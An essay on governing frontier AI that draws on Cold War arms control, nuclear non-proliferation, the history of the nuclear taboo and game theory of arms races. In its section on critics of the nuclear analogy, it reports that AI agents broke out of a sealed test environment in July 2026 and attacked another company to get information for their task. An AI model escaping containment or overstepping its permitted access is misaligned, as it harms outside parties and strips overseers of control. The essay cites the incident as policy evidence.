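# Cold War lessons for governing frontier AI: taboos and restraints on proliferation, military use and open release

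## What the Cold War restrained and what is proposed for AI

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, but they also accepted limits on what they would build, test, sell and use. Treaties set out some of these limits, while others were never written down. Several people who now propose rules for the most capable AI systems use these limits as a model, but their critics think it is a bad one.

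Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Within days the American magazine editor Freda Kirchwey was calling for a powerful international body to take charge of the bomb, as The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts. The US government proposed a version of this idea to the United Nations in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

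In 1953 President Eisenhower tried a different bargain, "Atoms for Peace", which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up using it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, followed in 1957. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes this period as a tense phase of the Cold War. In October 1962 Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two powers close to nuclear war. Agreements then came fairly quickly: a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and both the Biological Weapons Convention and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Relations soured at the end of the 1970s, and the next large step, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, came only in 1987. The START treaty on long-range weapons followed in July 1991, five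 months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Five kinds of restraint

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is law. Some Cold War restraints were only norms, while others had inspectors and budgets. The restraints fall into five kinds, which differ in what sustains them.

- A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat a breach as unthinkable or shameful, and not merely as costly. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers never signed a treaty among themselves against it.
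- A ban is a legal promise to do without something altogether, as when the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertook not to develop or stockpile germ weapons.
- Supplier controls are rules by which the countries that make key materials or equipment agree not to sell them freely. After India's nuclear test of 1974 the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group for this purpose.
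- A verified limit is a cap or a cut that each party can check. Under the INF Treaty the two superpowers destroyed a whole class of land-based missiles while the other side's inspectors watched.
- A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival, such as the teletype hotline of 1963, and it takes no weapons away from anybody.

Supplier controls can work against a buyer who never agreed to any restraint, while the other four kinds all depend on the party that could do the harm restraining itself. This difference matters for AI. Many arrangements combined more than one kind. The NPT, for instance, paired a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons with IAEA inspection.

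### Three proposals for AI

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Writers on AI policy often treat the two as one concept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, follows a common usage in which "frontier AI" means models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It is better to keep the concepts separate, because a model can fall well behind the newest systems and still have the capabilities that made it dangerous.

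Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone with those numbers and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies keep the weights of their best models on their own machines and sell access, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Open release, also called releasing open weights, means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Militarisation is the adoption of AI by armed forces, for uses ranging from office work and intelligence to targeting, weapons and nuclear command. Because the range is so wide, a call to restrain militarisation means little without specifying a use.

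The first proposal is non-proliferation. States with the most capable AI should keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states and groups, since each new holder might misuse them or lose control of them. Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the NPT in which only states with adequate regulation at home could hold powerful AI chips. His proposal appears in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), according to Hatz, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold the essential inputs from states that stay out. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) focus on "rogue actors" and would add security for chips and model weights. All three proposals borrow from nuclear supplier controls, with advanced chips in place of uranium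 and plutonium.

A second group of proposals concerns military use. The strongest would have armed forces keep AI out of any role in which an error could start or widen a war, beginning with the decision to launch nuclear weapons. On this last point, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never supplant human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus, though it was a statement by two leaders, with no inspectors to verify it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for much more. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and argues from Cold War parallels for a détente built on AI arms control.

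The third proposal is a norm against open release of risky frontier models. Under it, no developer would publish the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. This proposal has a less clear sponsor than the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues come near it when they call for securing model weights. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in June 2026 calling on government to stop the deployment of risky models, which would presumably include open releases. Companies already practise a milder restraint with closed models. Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model with a limited group, so that trusted parties could fix weaknesses in their software before others could exploit them.

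### Four conditions for restraint

Rivals cannot keep every limit that would be good to have. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth look for specific, well-defined capabilities to limit. According to Hatz, they judge a possible limit by whether all parties want it and whether it is technically feasible, which includes whether anyone can verify it. These criteria break down into four questions to ask about any proposed limit, old or new.

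The INF Treaty defined the missiles it covered by their range, which engineers can measure. Software has few comparable features, and the same model may plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Hickey (2024), one of the studies that Hatz reviews, concludes from the INF Treaty that governments would have to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before they could hope to check compliance.

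Breaches of limits on AI would be hard to detect. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, points out that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders could observe. A bystander cannot see an AI system at work, which is the main reason for the interest in chips, since they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue for governing computing hardware but concede two weaknesses in the parallel with uranium. Chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and the release of trained weights could undermine controls on hardware. Baker (2023) is more hopeful and thinks governments could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have already coped with, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

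Agreement on a limit depends partly on whether each side gains if all comply. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from third parties. Some American writers deny that any such shared interest exists for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power significantly, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. A government that expects to gain an advantage has little reason to accept a limit, even one that its rival would honour.

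These restraints differ in how many actors must comply. Two governments could settle a missile treaty between them, and a supplier control needs only the makers of the scarce part, who may be few. A norm against open release needs every developer able to train a frontier model, in every country, because a single release makes the model available to everyone. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) stresses that open releases are hard to contain and that the industry is decentralised.

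A bad answer to one question does not by itself make a limit unworkable. Detecting cheating matters much less when a weapon is of so little use to a government that it would do without it even if its rival cheated, but it matters more than anything else when cheating could win a war.

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

Writers on AI and the people who build it compare it to nuclear technology more often than to any other technology that the Cold War powers tried to limit. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI frequently cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to it as well. People who want no restraint also use the nuclear comparison. War on the Rocks cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a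 programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb, to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary called the present competition "Manhattan Project 2".

Academics use the nuclear comparison in more varied ways. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and found 43. Some draw on the 1940s, when scientists could foresee the bomb but did not yet have it. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation of nuclear power stations. The scholars in her sample tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a broadly applicable technology rather than a specific weapon, but they accept that military applications could lead to an arms race.

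Hatz's main finding is that most objections to the comparison overlook how the authors she reviewed use it. Few of them copy a nuclear institution. Instead, they borrow concepts such as deterrence, or use the early history to show that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of a technology. They also look for nuclear policies that would fail for AI because the two technologies differ, and identifying these is still useful. This seems right, but Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so authors who think the comparison worthless were unlikely to be in her sample. Her review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy but weaker evidence that they should use it.

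Nor does it rescue proposals that really do use a nuclear institution as a template, and against these the critics have four objections.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval's version, begins by arguing that people remember the nuclear record too kindly. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, combined with security guarantees. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons regardless. On this account, superpower pressure, cost and luck deserve more credit for limiting proliferation than treaties and inspectors do. If so, a similar treaty for AI might do little without similar pressure behind it. The nuclear order would still be a useful model, but more for that pressure than for its treaties.

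AI is also used in almost every industry, while nuclear technology has fairly few uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it a conceptual mistake to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, and gives this difference as its first reason. The objection is strongest against controls on chips, because the chips that could train a dangerous model also train harmless ones, and a country that goes without them loses both. It is much weaker against a rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch, because that rule does no harm to the civilian economy.

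Private companies build most frontier AI, and they move faster than states can regulate them. According to War on the Rocks, a US president alone can order a nuclear launch, but voters chose that president, and Congress and the armed forces provide at least some check. The head of an AI company decides whether to release a model without any democratic mandate. AI companies also make money by spreading their product, whereas nuclear states guard their weapons closely. Companies can lose control of AI even inside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) concludes that the laboratories have become powerful actors in global security, and that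 their decisions about whether and how to release a model directly affect risk.

This means that a government cannot promise another government much about AI until it can bind its own firms, although those firms are still within reach of the law. In the podcast conversation *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) therefore argue that the domestic work is harder and more urgent, and that international frameworks should come after it.

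The last objection is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 1945 everyone could see what the bomb did. The evidence of AI's dangers so far consists of warnings and incidents like the one in July, which caused no large-scale damage and were far from most people's experience. According to Digi24's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, such incidents are individually unlikely to produce the sustained political pressure that a lasting system of oversight requires. Experts also disagree about which dangers to fear. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* reports the view that parallels with the bomb distract from more realistic dangers, such as the failure of an AI system that runs national infrastructure.

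The chronology supports this objection less than one might expect. The most ambitious plan for nuclear control was proposed within a year of Hiroshima, when the shock was freshest, and it failed. The NPT came more than twenty years later, after both superpowers had built large arsenals and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened them. A catastrophe can prompt a proposal, but Hiroshima did not persuade the Soviet Union that the plan was fair.

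## How the taboo on using nuclear weapons formed and held

Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans in one survey approved of the atomic attacks on Japan. Most officials saw the attacks as an extension of the bombing that had already destroyed other cities. The fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, finds that nuclear weapons carried no particular moral stigma at this point. The stigma developed over roughly the next fifteen years, and for much of that time the US government tried to prevent it.

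Tannenwald uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945, because a weapon can go unused for many reasons, including a shortage of it. Scholars mostly argue about which of those reasons mattered.

### Korea and the attempt to make the bomb ordinary

Truman ordered the 1945 attacks, but he always treated the bomb as different from other weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he received reports and photographs of the damage and stopped further atomic attacks. The following year he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission and reserved the decision to use them for the president. He also began the build-up that put nuclear weapons at the centre of American strategy, so in 1950 it was unclear what he would do with them in a war.

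North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in late November Chinese troops entered the war in force and threatened the American-led armies with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb but could hardly reach the United States with one yet. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, examined records of the Truman government's discussions and found several reasons for not using nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more. They also saw few useful targets in Korea, and they worried that if a bomb failed to decide the battle, nobody would fear the weapon afterwards.

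Foreign opinion also mattered. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", even where its military results were no different from those of ordinary bombs. When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

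President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with fewer doubts about using nuclear weapons than his predecessor. The American stockpile had grown from 250 weapons in 1949 to 1,187, and it now included "tactical" weapons small enough for a battlefield. In February his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In March Eisenhower agreed with him that they would have to destroy the "tabu". In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China with atomic weapons if the Korean War truce talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald acknowledges that non-use in 1953 owed much to this timing. She credits the emerging taboo only with preventing a casual resort to the bomb, which left time for the war to end in another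 way.

That October the Korean plan became general policy when Eisenhower approved a national security paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". At the end of 1954, NATO adopted the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as a response to a Soviet conventional attack. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets as one would use a bullet. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling (2005) reads these statements more as exhortation than as decisions, and adds that nobody can dispel a taboo by declaring it extinct.

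Dulles seems to have understood this, because he also looked for an occasion to break the taboo. In 1954, when Communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs discussed using atomic bombs to defend it. Schelling reports that McGeorge Bundy, a later national security adviser who wrote a history of nuclear decisions, thought the two men partly wanted to make the bomb internationally acceptable. In Korea, a general had wanted to use the bomb partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had. People who dislike a norm may want to breach it when little is at stake, so that it will not constrain them later.

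By 1957 Dulles had conceded that world opinion would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars. He told the council that if the United States used them, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would have another way to fight. In September 1964 President Johnson said publicly that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. He said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling takes the number to show that Johnson was treating the years of abstention as an investment which a single use would destroy.

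### Vietnam and the Gulf

Vietnam tested the norm more severely, because the United States lost there to a small country with no nuclear weapons. The United States had plenty of warheads by then, and many possible targets, including ports, bridges, railways and airfields. Bundy, who advised both Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that low-yield weapons might even have killed fewer people than the war did. He recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little influence on the decision not to use them.

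Fear of a wider war may also have restrained American leaders. They worried that invading North Vietnam, or striking it with nuclear weapons, would bring China into the war, and that they might then need nuclear weapons to win. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk smaller than the politicians did, and their willingness to take it appalled McNamara. Tannenwald counts the risk as evidence for the rival explanation. She argues only that, because officials could not agree on how large it was, political and moral objections weighed more with many of them. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger explored nuclear options and made vague threats. Tannenwald thinks both knew that other people's beliefs constrained them, whether or not they shared those beliefs.

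In the 1991 Gulf War, the US government gave hardly any serious thought to using nuclear weapons against Iraq. Tannenwald takes this as a sign that the norm against using them had matured. By then people regarded nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and some said that only a barbarian would use them. But Iraq had chemical weapons and had shown it was willing to use them. Schelling is confident that if Iraq had killed large numbers of American soldiers with gas, and the president had felt bound to escalate, the president would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, because American forces had trained with them and despised poison. Iraq did not use gas on American soldiers, so the president never faced that choice. The war is therefore good evidence that nuclear use had dropped out of ordinary planning, but not that it would have stayed out if the war had gone badly.

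### How the stigma grew

Tannenwald explains the change by four processes that ran side by side and reinforced one another.

Public protest is the best known of the forces that helped form the taboo. The movement against the bomb was small until an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Fallout alarmed people most. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Scientists, churches, pacifists and housewives campaigned for an end to testing, and in 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer made the case on the radio to a very large audience. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

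The movement also changed how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to poison. American officials had worried about this comparison since 1945, when the War Department played down reports of radiation sickness from Japan.

Governments that had no nuclear weapons, or fewer of them, also pushed against their use, for their own reasons. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed a ban on use while building its own arsenal. It would have given up less under a ban because it had a larger conventional army. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition against the bomb that drew 500 million signatures. At the United Nations, a commission in 1948 defined a category of "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological ones, separate from all other weapons. From 1961 the non-aligned states had the votes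 to pass resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity. The United States voted against such resolutions, but it had to keep defending its position and felt obliged to show some progress on arms control. Washington called the Soviet campaign propaganda, with some justice, but in Tannenwald's account the campaign worked because Western protesters and developing countries were sincerely making the same demand.

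The convictions of particular leaders mattered too. Truman's revulsion is the clearest case, but McNamara and Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, also let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, even though that was not NATO's official policy. Tannenwald writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed differently or not at all.

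Finally, repetition strengthened the taboo, as each war that ended without nuclear use became a precedent for the next, whatever the original reason for restraint. Restraint that came from a shortage of bombs in 1950 could thus contribute to a sense of obligation in 1964. Schelling says nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have refrained from using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, or Britain in the Falklands, if Nixon had used them even sparingly in Vietnam. A nuclear attack might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have shown that the weapons were effective and saved lives on both sides.

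After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, governments began to write down parts of the norm. The partial test ban came in 1963, and in 1967 the United States joined a treaty for a nuclear-free Latin America, its first legal limit on where it might use nuclear weapons. In 1978 the nuclear powers gave political assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of this amounted to a ban on use. The United States has always resisted one, partly because it has promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary.

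### A cost, or not an option at all

A norm can restrain a government in two ways. It can make leaders who are considering an act weigh the anger it would provoke among allies and voters, or it can keep them from considering the act at all.

Eisenhower and Dulles had no moral objection of their own to using nuclear weapons. They treated the taboo as a political consequence to weigh against the benefits of use, and discussed whether the United States could repair relations with its allies afterwards. Leaders who think this way will use the bomb if they have a strong enough reason. Truman came closer to seeing its use as something one does not do. Tannenwald argues that the norm moved towards Truman's view between the Korean War and the Gulf War.

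The records are much better evidence for the early part of this claim. Eisenhower complained about the taboo in secret meetings while trying to win over his own advisers, so he had no foreign audience to bluff and little apparent reason to complain about a constraint he did not feel. The later, stronger taboo, under which nobody even considers using nuclear weapons, should leave few records, but leaders may also not mention nuclear weapons because they would be useless. Schelling never heard anyone raise the possibility that the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, and he takes this silence as proof that the Soviets had absorbed the inhibition. He may be right, but the Soviet army would also have struggled to find guerrilla targets worth attacking with nuclear weapons.

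Practical and moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons are hard to separate neatly. During the Korean War, officers who wanted to use the bomb saw good targets for it, while those who opposed its use saw none. Few people thought that there were excellent targets but that using the bomb would still be wrong. American forces had also trained very little for tactical nuclear war, in part because Truman had shown little interest in it.

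### Tradition, bright line or deterrence

The political scientist T. V. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, thinks the word "taboo" is too strong. A true taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, but nuclear states have planned for nuclear use and considered it in many crises. He prefers to call non-use a tradition. He argues that the weapons' effects are so horrifying that any state that used them would damage its reputation. Governments that foresee this deter themselves, and over time their restraint becomes a tradition that partly binds them. Governments can also change a tradition, and Paul was worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had recently widened the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. His earlier book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, adds that non-nuclear states have started or continued wars with nuclear powers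 in the expectation that those powers would not use nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald replies that prohibitions seldom begin as absolutes. They gradually narrow the situations in which an act seems legitimate, and for nuclear weapons little more than the last resort remains. Her "taboo" and Paul's "tradition" are closer than they sound. The loss of reputation Paul describes is much the same as the damage Eisenhower and Dulles complained of, and for the 1950s "tradition" fits the evidence better. The difference matters more for the future, because if governments avoid using nuclear weapons only because they would suffer too much for it, a desperate enough government will use them.

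Neither account quite explains why the line falls between nuclear and conventional weapons. It does not depend on the amount of destruction, because by the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling argues that "none" is a natural place to stop. Two enemies can both recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without discussing it, but once an army has used a small one, there is no obvious stopping point before the large ones. He finds similar limits in the Korean War, when the Americans did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft on their way to bomb American targets touched down at North Korean airstrips to keep within the unspoken rules.

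This reasoning helps explain some otherwise odd decisions. In the late 1970s President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with comparatively little blast. Its opponents feared that it would seem more usable than other nuclear weapons and so weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts all dismissed it without argument, because even nuclear explosions for a good purpose would make nuclear explosions seem more normal.

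Tannenwald objects that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not natural, since few people saw it in 1945 and it took years of politics to establish. This is a fair point about the line's origin. But a line without exceptions is easier to defend than one that depends on yield or target, and this probably helped it survive Dulles's efforts to remove it.

Realists, who explain states' actions by power and interest, argue that governments did not use nuclear weapons because they feared nuclear retaliation. This surely explains much of the restraint between the superpowers from about the end of the 1950s, and neither Tannenwald nor Schelling denies it. But it does not explain restraint towards enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald cites such restraint by the United States in the first ten years of the nuclear age and again in Vietnam, by Britain in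 the Falklands in 1982, and by the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, has offered a broader realist reading in which governments also had other prudent reasons for restraint, above all to avoid setting a precedent. The evidence from the early years is against him. Tannenwald found few signs that officials during the Korean War worried about showing that nuclear weapons were usable, and Schelling does not remember this as an important consideration either. The concern became important in the 1960s, when governments began to fear that many more countries would get the bomb.

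However, she chose wars in which the enemy could not retaliate, because she could separate the taboo from deterrence only in those cases. Her case studies therefore cannot show how much the taboo added to restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. A nuclear war between them would have done the most damage, and mutual vulnerability already gave each side a strong reason to hold back.

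### What survey experiments found

If public revulsion helped to create the taboo, surveys should show it. American approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But these polls asked people to judge a past decision, with no lives still at stake.

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) ran an experiment that asked Americans about a possible nuclear strike. They found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and few signs that respondents considered it unthinkable. Respondents' answers depended mostly on how militarily useful the weapons would be.

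*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice by giving a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in July 2015. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between sending troops to march on Tehran and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). The ground war would have killed 20,000 American soldiers, according to a Harvard Crimson (2017) report on a talk by Sagan. About 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent still approved when the researchers raised the number of civilian dead to two million.

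The second figure is more disturbing, because twenty times as many deaths made almost no difference. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread moral rule against killing civilians, let alone a special one against nuclear weapons.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use invented scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents encountered a challenge to the norm during a partisan contest. The objection has some force, because a real president who proposed a nuclear strike would face opponents, allies and generals who said it was wrong, and a short news story includes few of them. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) goes further and calls the whole body of survey research theoretically problematic, though it grants that the evidence for weak public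 constraints is impressive.

Another difficulty is that if a taboo works by keeping people from considering an option, an experiment that presents the option has already removed much of the taboo. The experiment measures how people respond once someone in authority has seriously proposed nuclear use. This is still worth knowing, because a president who wanted to use the bomb would present it the same way.

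The surveys are weaker evidence about leaders, because a president is responsible for what follows and respondents are not. The finding that many Americans would accept nuclear use is also not new. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while many more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. Truman's officials thus expected a fairly permissive public at home, but opinion abroad still mattered to them that autumn, a constraint that a survey of Americans could not have detected.

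Later survey experiments in the United States and India, described in a Lawfare article, tested the foreign part of the prediction. They randomly varied which country used nuclear weapons, for example in a war with Iran. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported a nuclear attack by an ally or partner, and support was no lower than when their own government carried it out. So nuclear use may do less diplomatic damage than Dulles believed, although the surveys covered only two countries and none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. Leaders act on the reaction they expect, so even a mistaken fear of world opinion can restrain them while it lasts.

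Given these experiments, it would be unwise to rely on the American public to stop a president from using nuclear weapons in the middle of a bloody war, but the experiments are much weaker evidence that presidents have been unconstrained.

### Making a taboo on purpose

Many people worked for parts of the nuclear taboo, but nobody planned the whole. Anyone who wants to create a similar taboo can learn something from how those people succeeded.

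Two of the conditions for restraint were unusually easy to meet. The taboo ruled out any use of nuclear weapons, and the whole world would know of a breach within hours. Several proposals for AI lack such a clear line. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch comes close, but "dangerous capability" is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Dulles's record suggests that opponents will try to weaken any such threshold, starting with the cases that look harmless.

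But a sharp line between forbidden and permitted weapons makes the permitted ones look more acceptable. The United States dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the combined power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have shielded such bombing from criticism.

Visibility can also endanger the taboo. Taboos within a society, such as the one on incest, survive many violations because most are private and a large community remains to condemn them. There are far fewer states, and all of them would see a nuclear attack. Tannenwald therefore thinks even a limited use could destroy the taboo, depending largely on whether other governments condemned or copied it. She also doubts that the taboo means anything to terrorists, who might enjoy breaking it. Stigma works on people who care about their standing, so governments still have to secure nuclear material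 against those who don't.

The taboo depended on people keeping the harm of nuclear weapons vivid. In 1945 most Americans saw Hiroshima as the end of a war. Survivors and campaigners turned it into a warning, and the Nobel committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* recalls that the survivors were silenced and neglected as they did so. The committee gave that year's Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese survivors' organisation, almost eighty years after the attack. Most of its members probably have little time left to tell their story, and later generations will have no memories of their own to replace theirs.

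It is harder to say whether a taboo can form before any disaster. The best comparison is poison gas. In 1899, before any army had a usable gas weapon, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells, and its enemies soon replied in kind. In the Second World War the armies in Europe had gas but did not use it. Tannenwald points out that a weapon that had worked in one war had never before gone unused in the next. Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argues in a line she quotes that such norms rarely make violations impossible, but make them less likely by raising the threshold for a legitimate exception. In 1899 that threshold was still so low that a different container was enough to get round the ban. A prohibition strong enough to restrain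 armies at war formed only after gas had been used in the First World War.

The nuclear case is a little more encouraging, because fallout from tests, rather than the destruction of a city, set off mass protest. The fallout had reached the milk that families drank. The neutron bomb is more encouraging still, since public opposition helped to stop it before it had hurt anyone. Its opponents persuaded people that it belonged in a category of weapons they already considered forbidden.

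A new rule can gain force from the stigma attached to an old one. Most people already feel strongly about the prohibition on germ weapons, which covers a model that helps someone make one. Those who want a taboo on publishing model weights, which the prohibition does not cover, would have to link the two as clearly as scientists and protesters once linked the bomb to poison.

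## Why rivals in an arms race accept limits

The taboo restrained the use of nuclear weapons but not their manufacture. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together owned about 60,000 warheads. Limiting what it built meant each government had to give up a possible advantage without being sure that the other would do the same. Whether this is sensible depends largely on what each side expects to gain by racing, as a simple game shows.

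### A race as a game

Two rival powers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the value of each outcome to one power, and the same values apply to the other with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose two rival powers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each power does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a government certain that its rival will hold back still gains more by racing.

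Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2. A government still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to hold back if its rival holds back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one half. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Two governments in a stag hunt may race only because each expects the other to, even though neither wants to.

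The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone is 2.5, a government needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. If the payoff for restraint alone is 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the government would notice a breach early and catch up, it needs to be only one-third sure.

Real rivals also choose repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. Compared with continued restraint, a side that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating leaves a government worse off if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. But the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other side can see the breach and the cheat cannot win outright before the other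 side responds.

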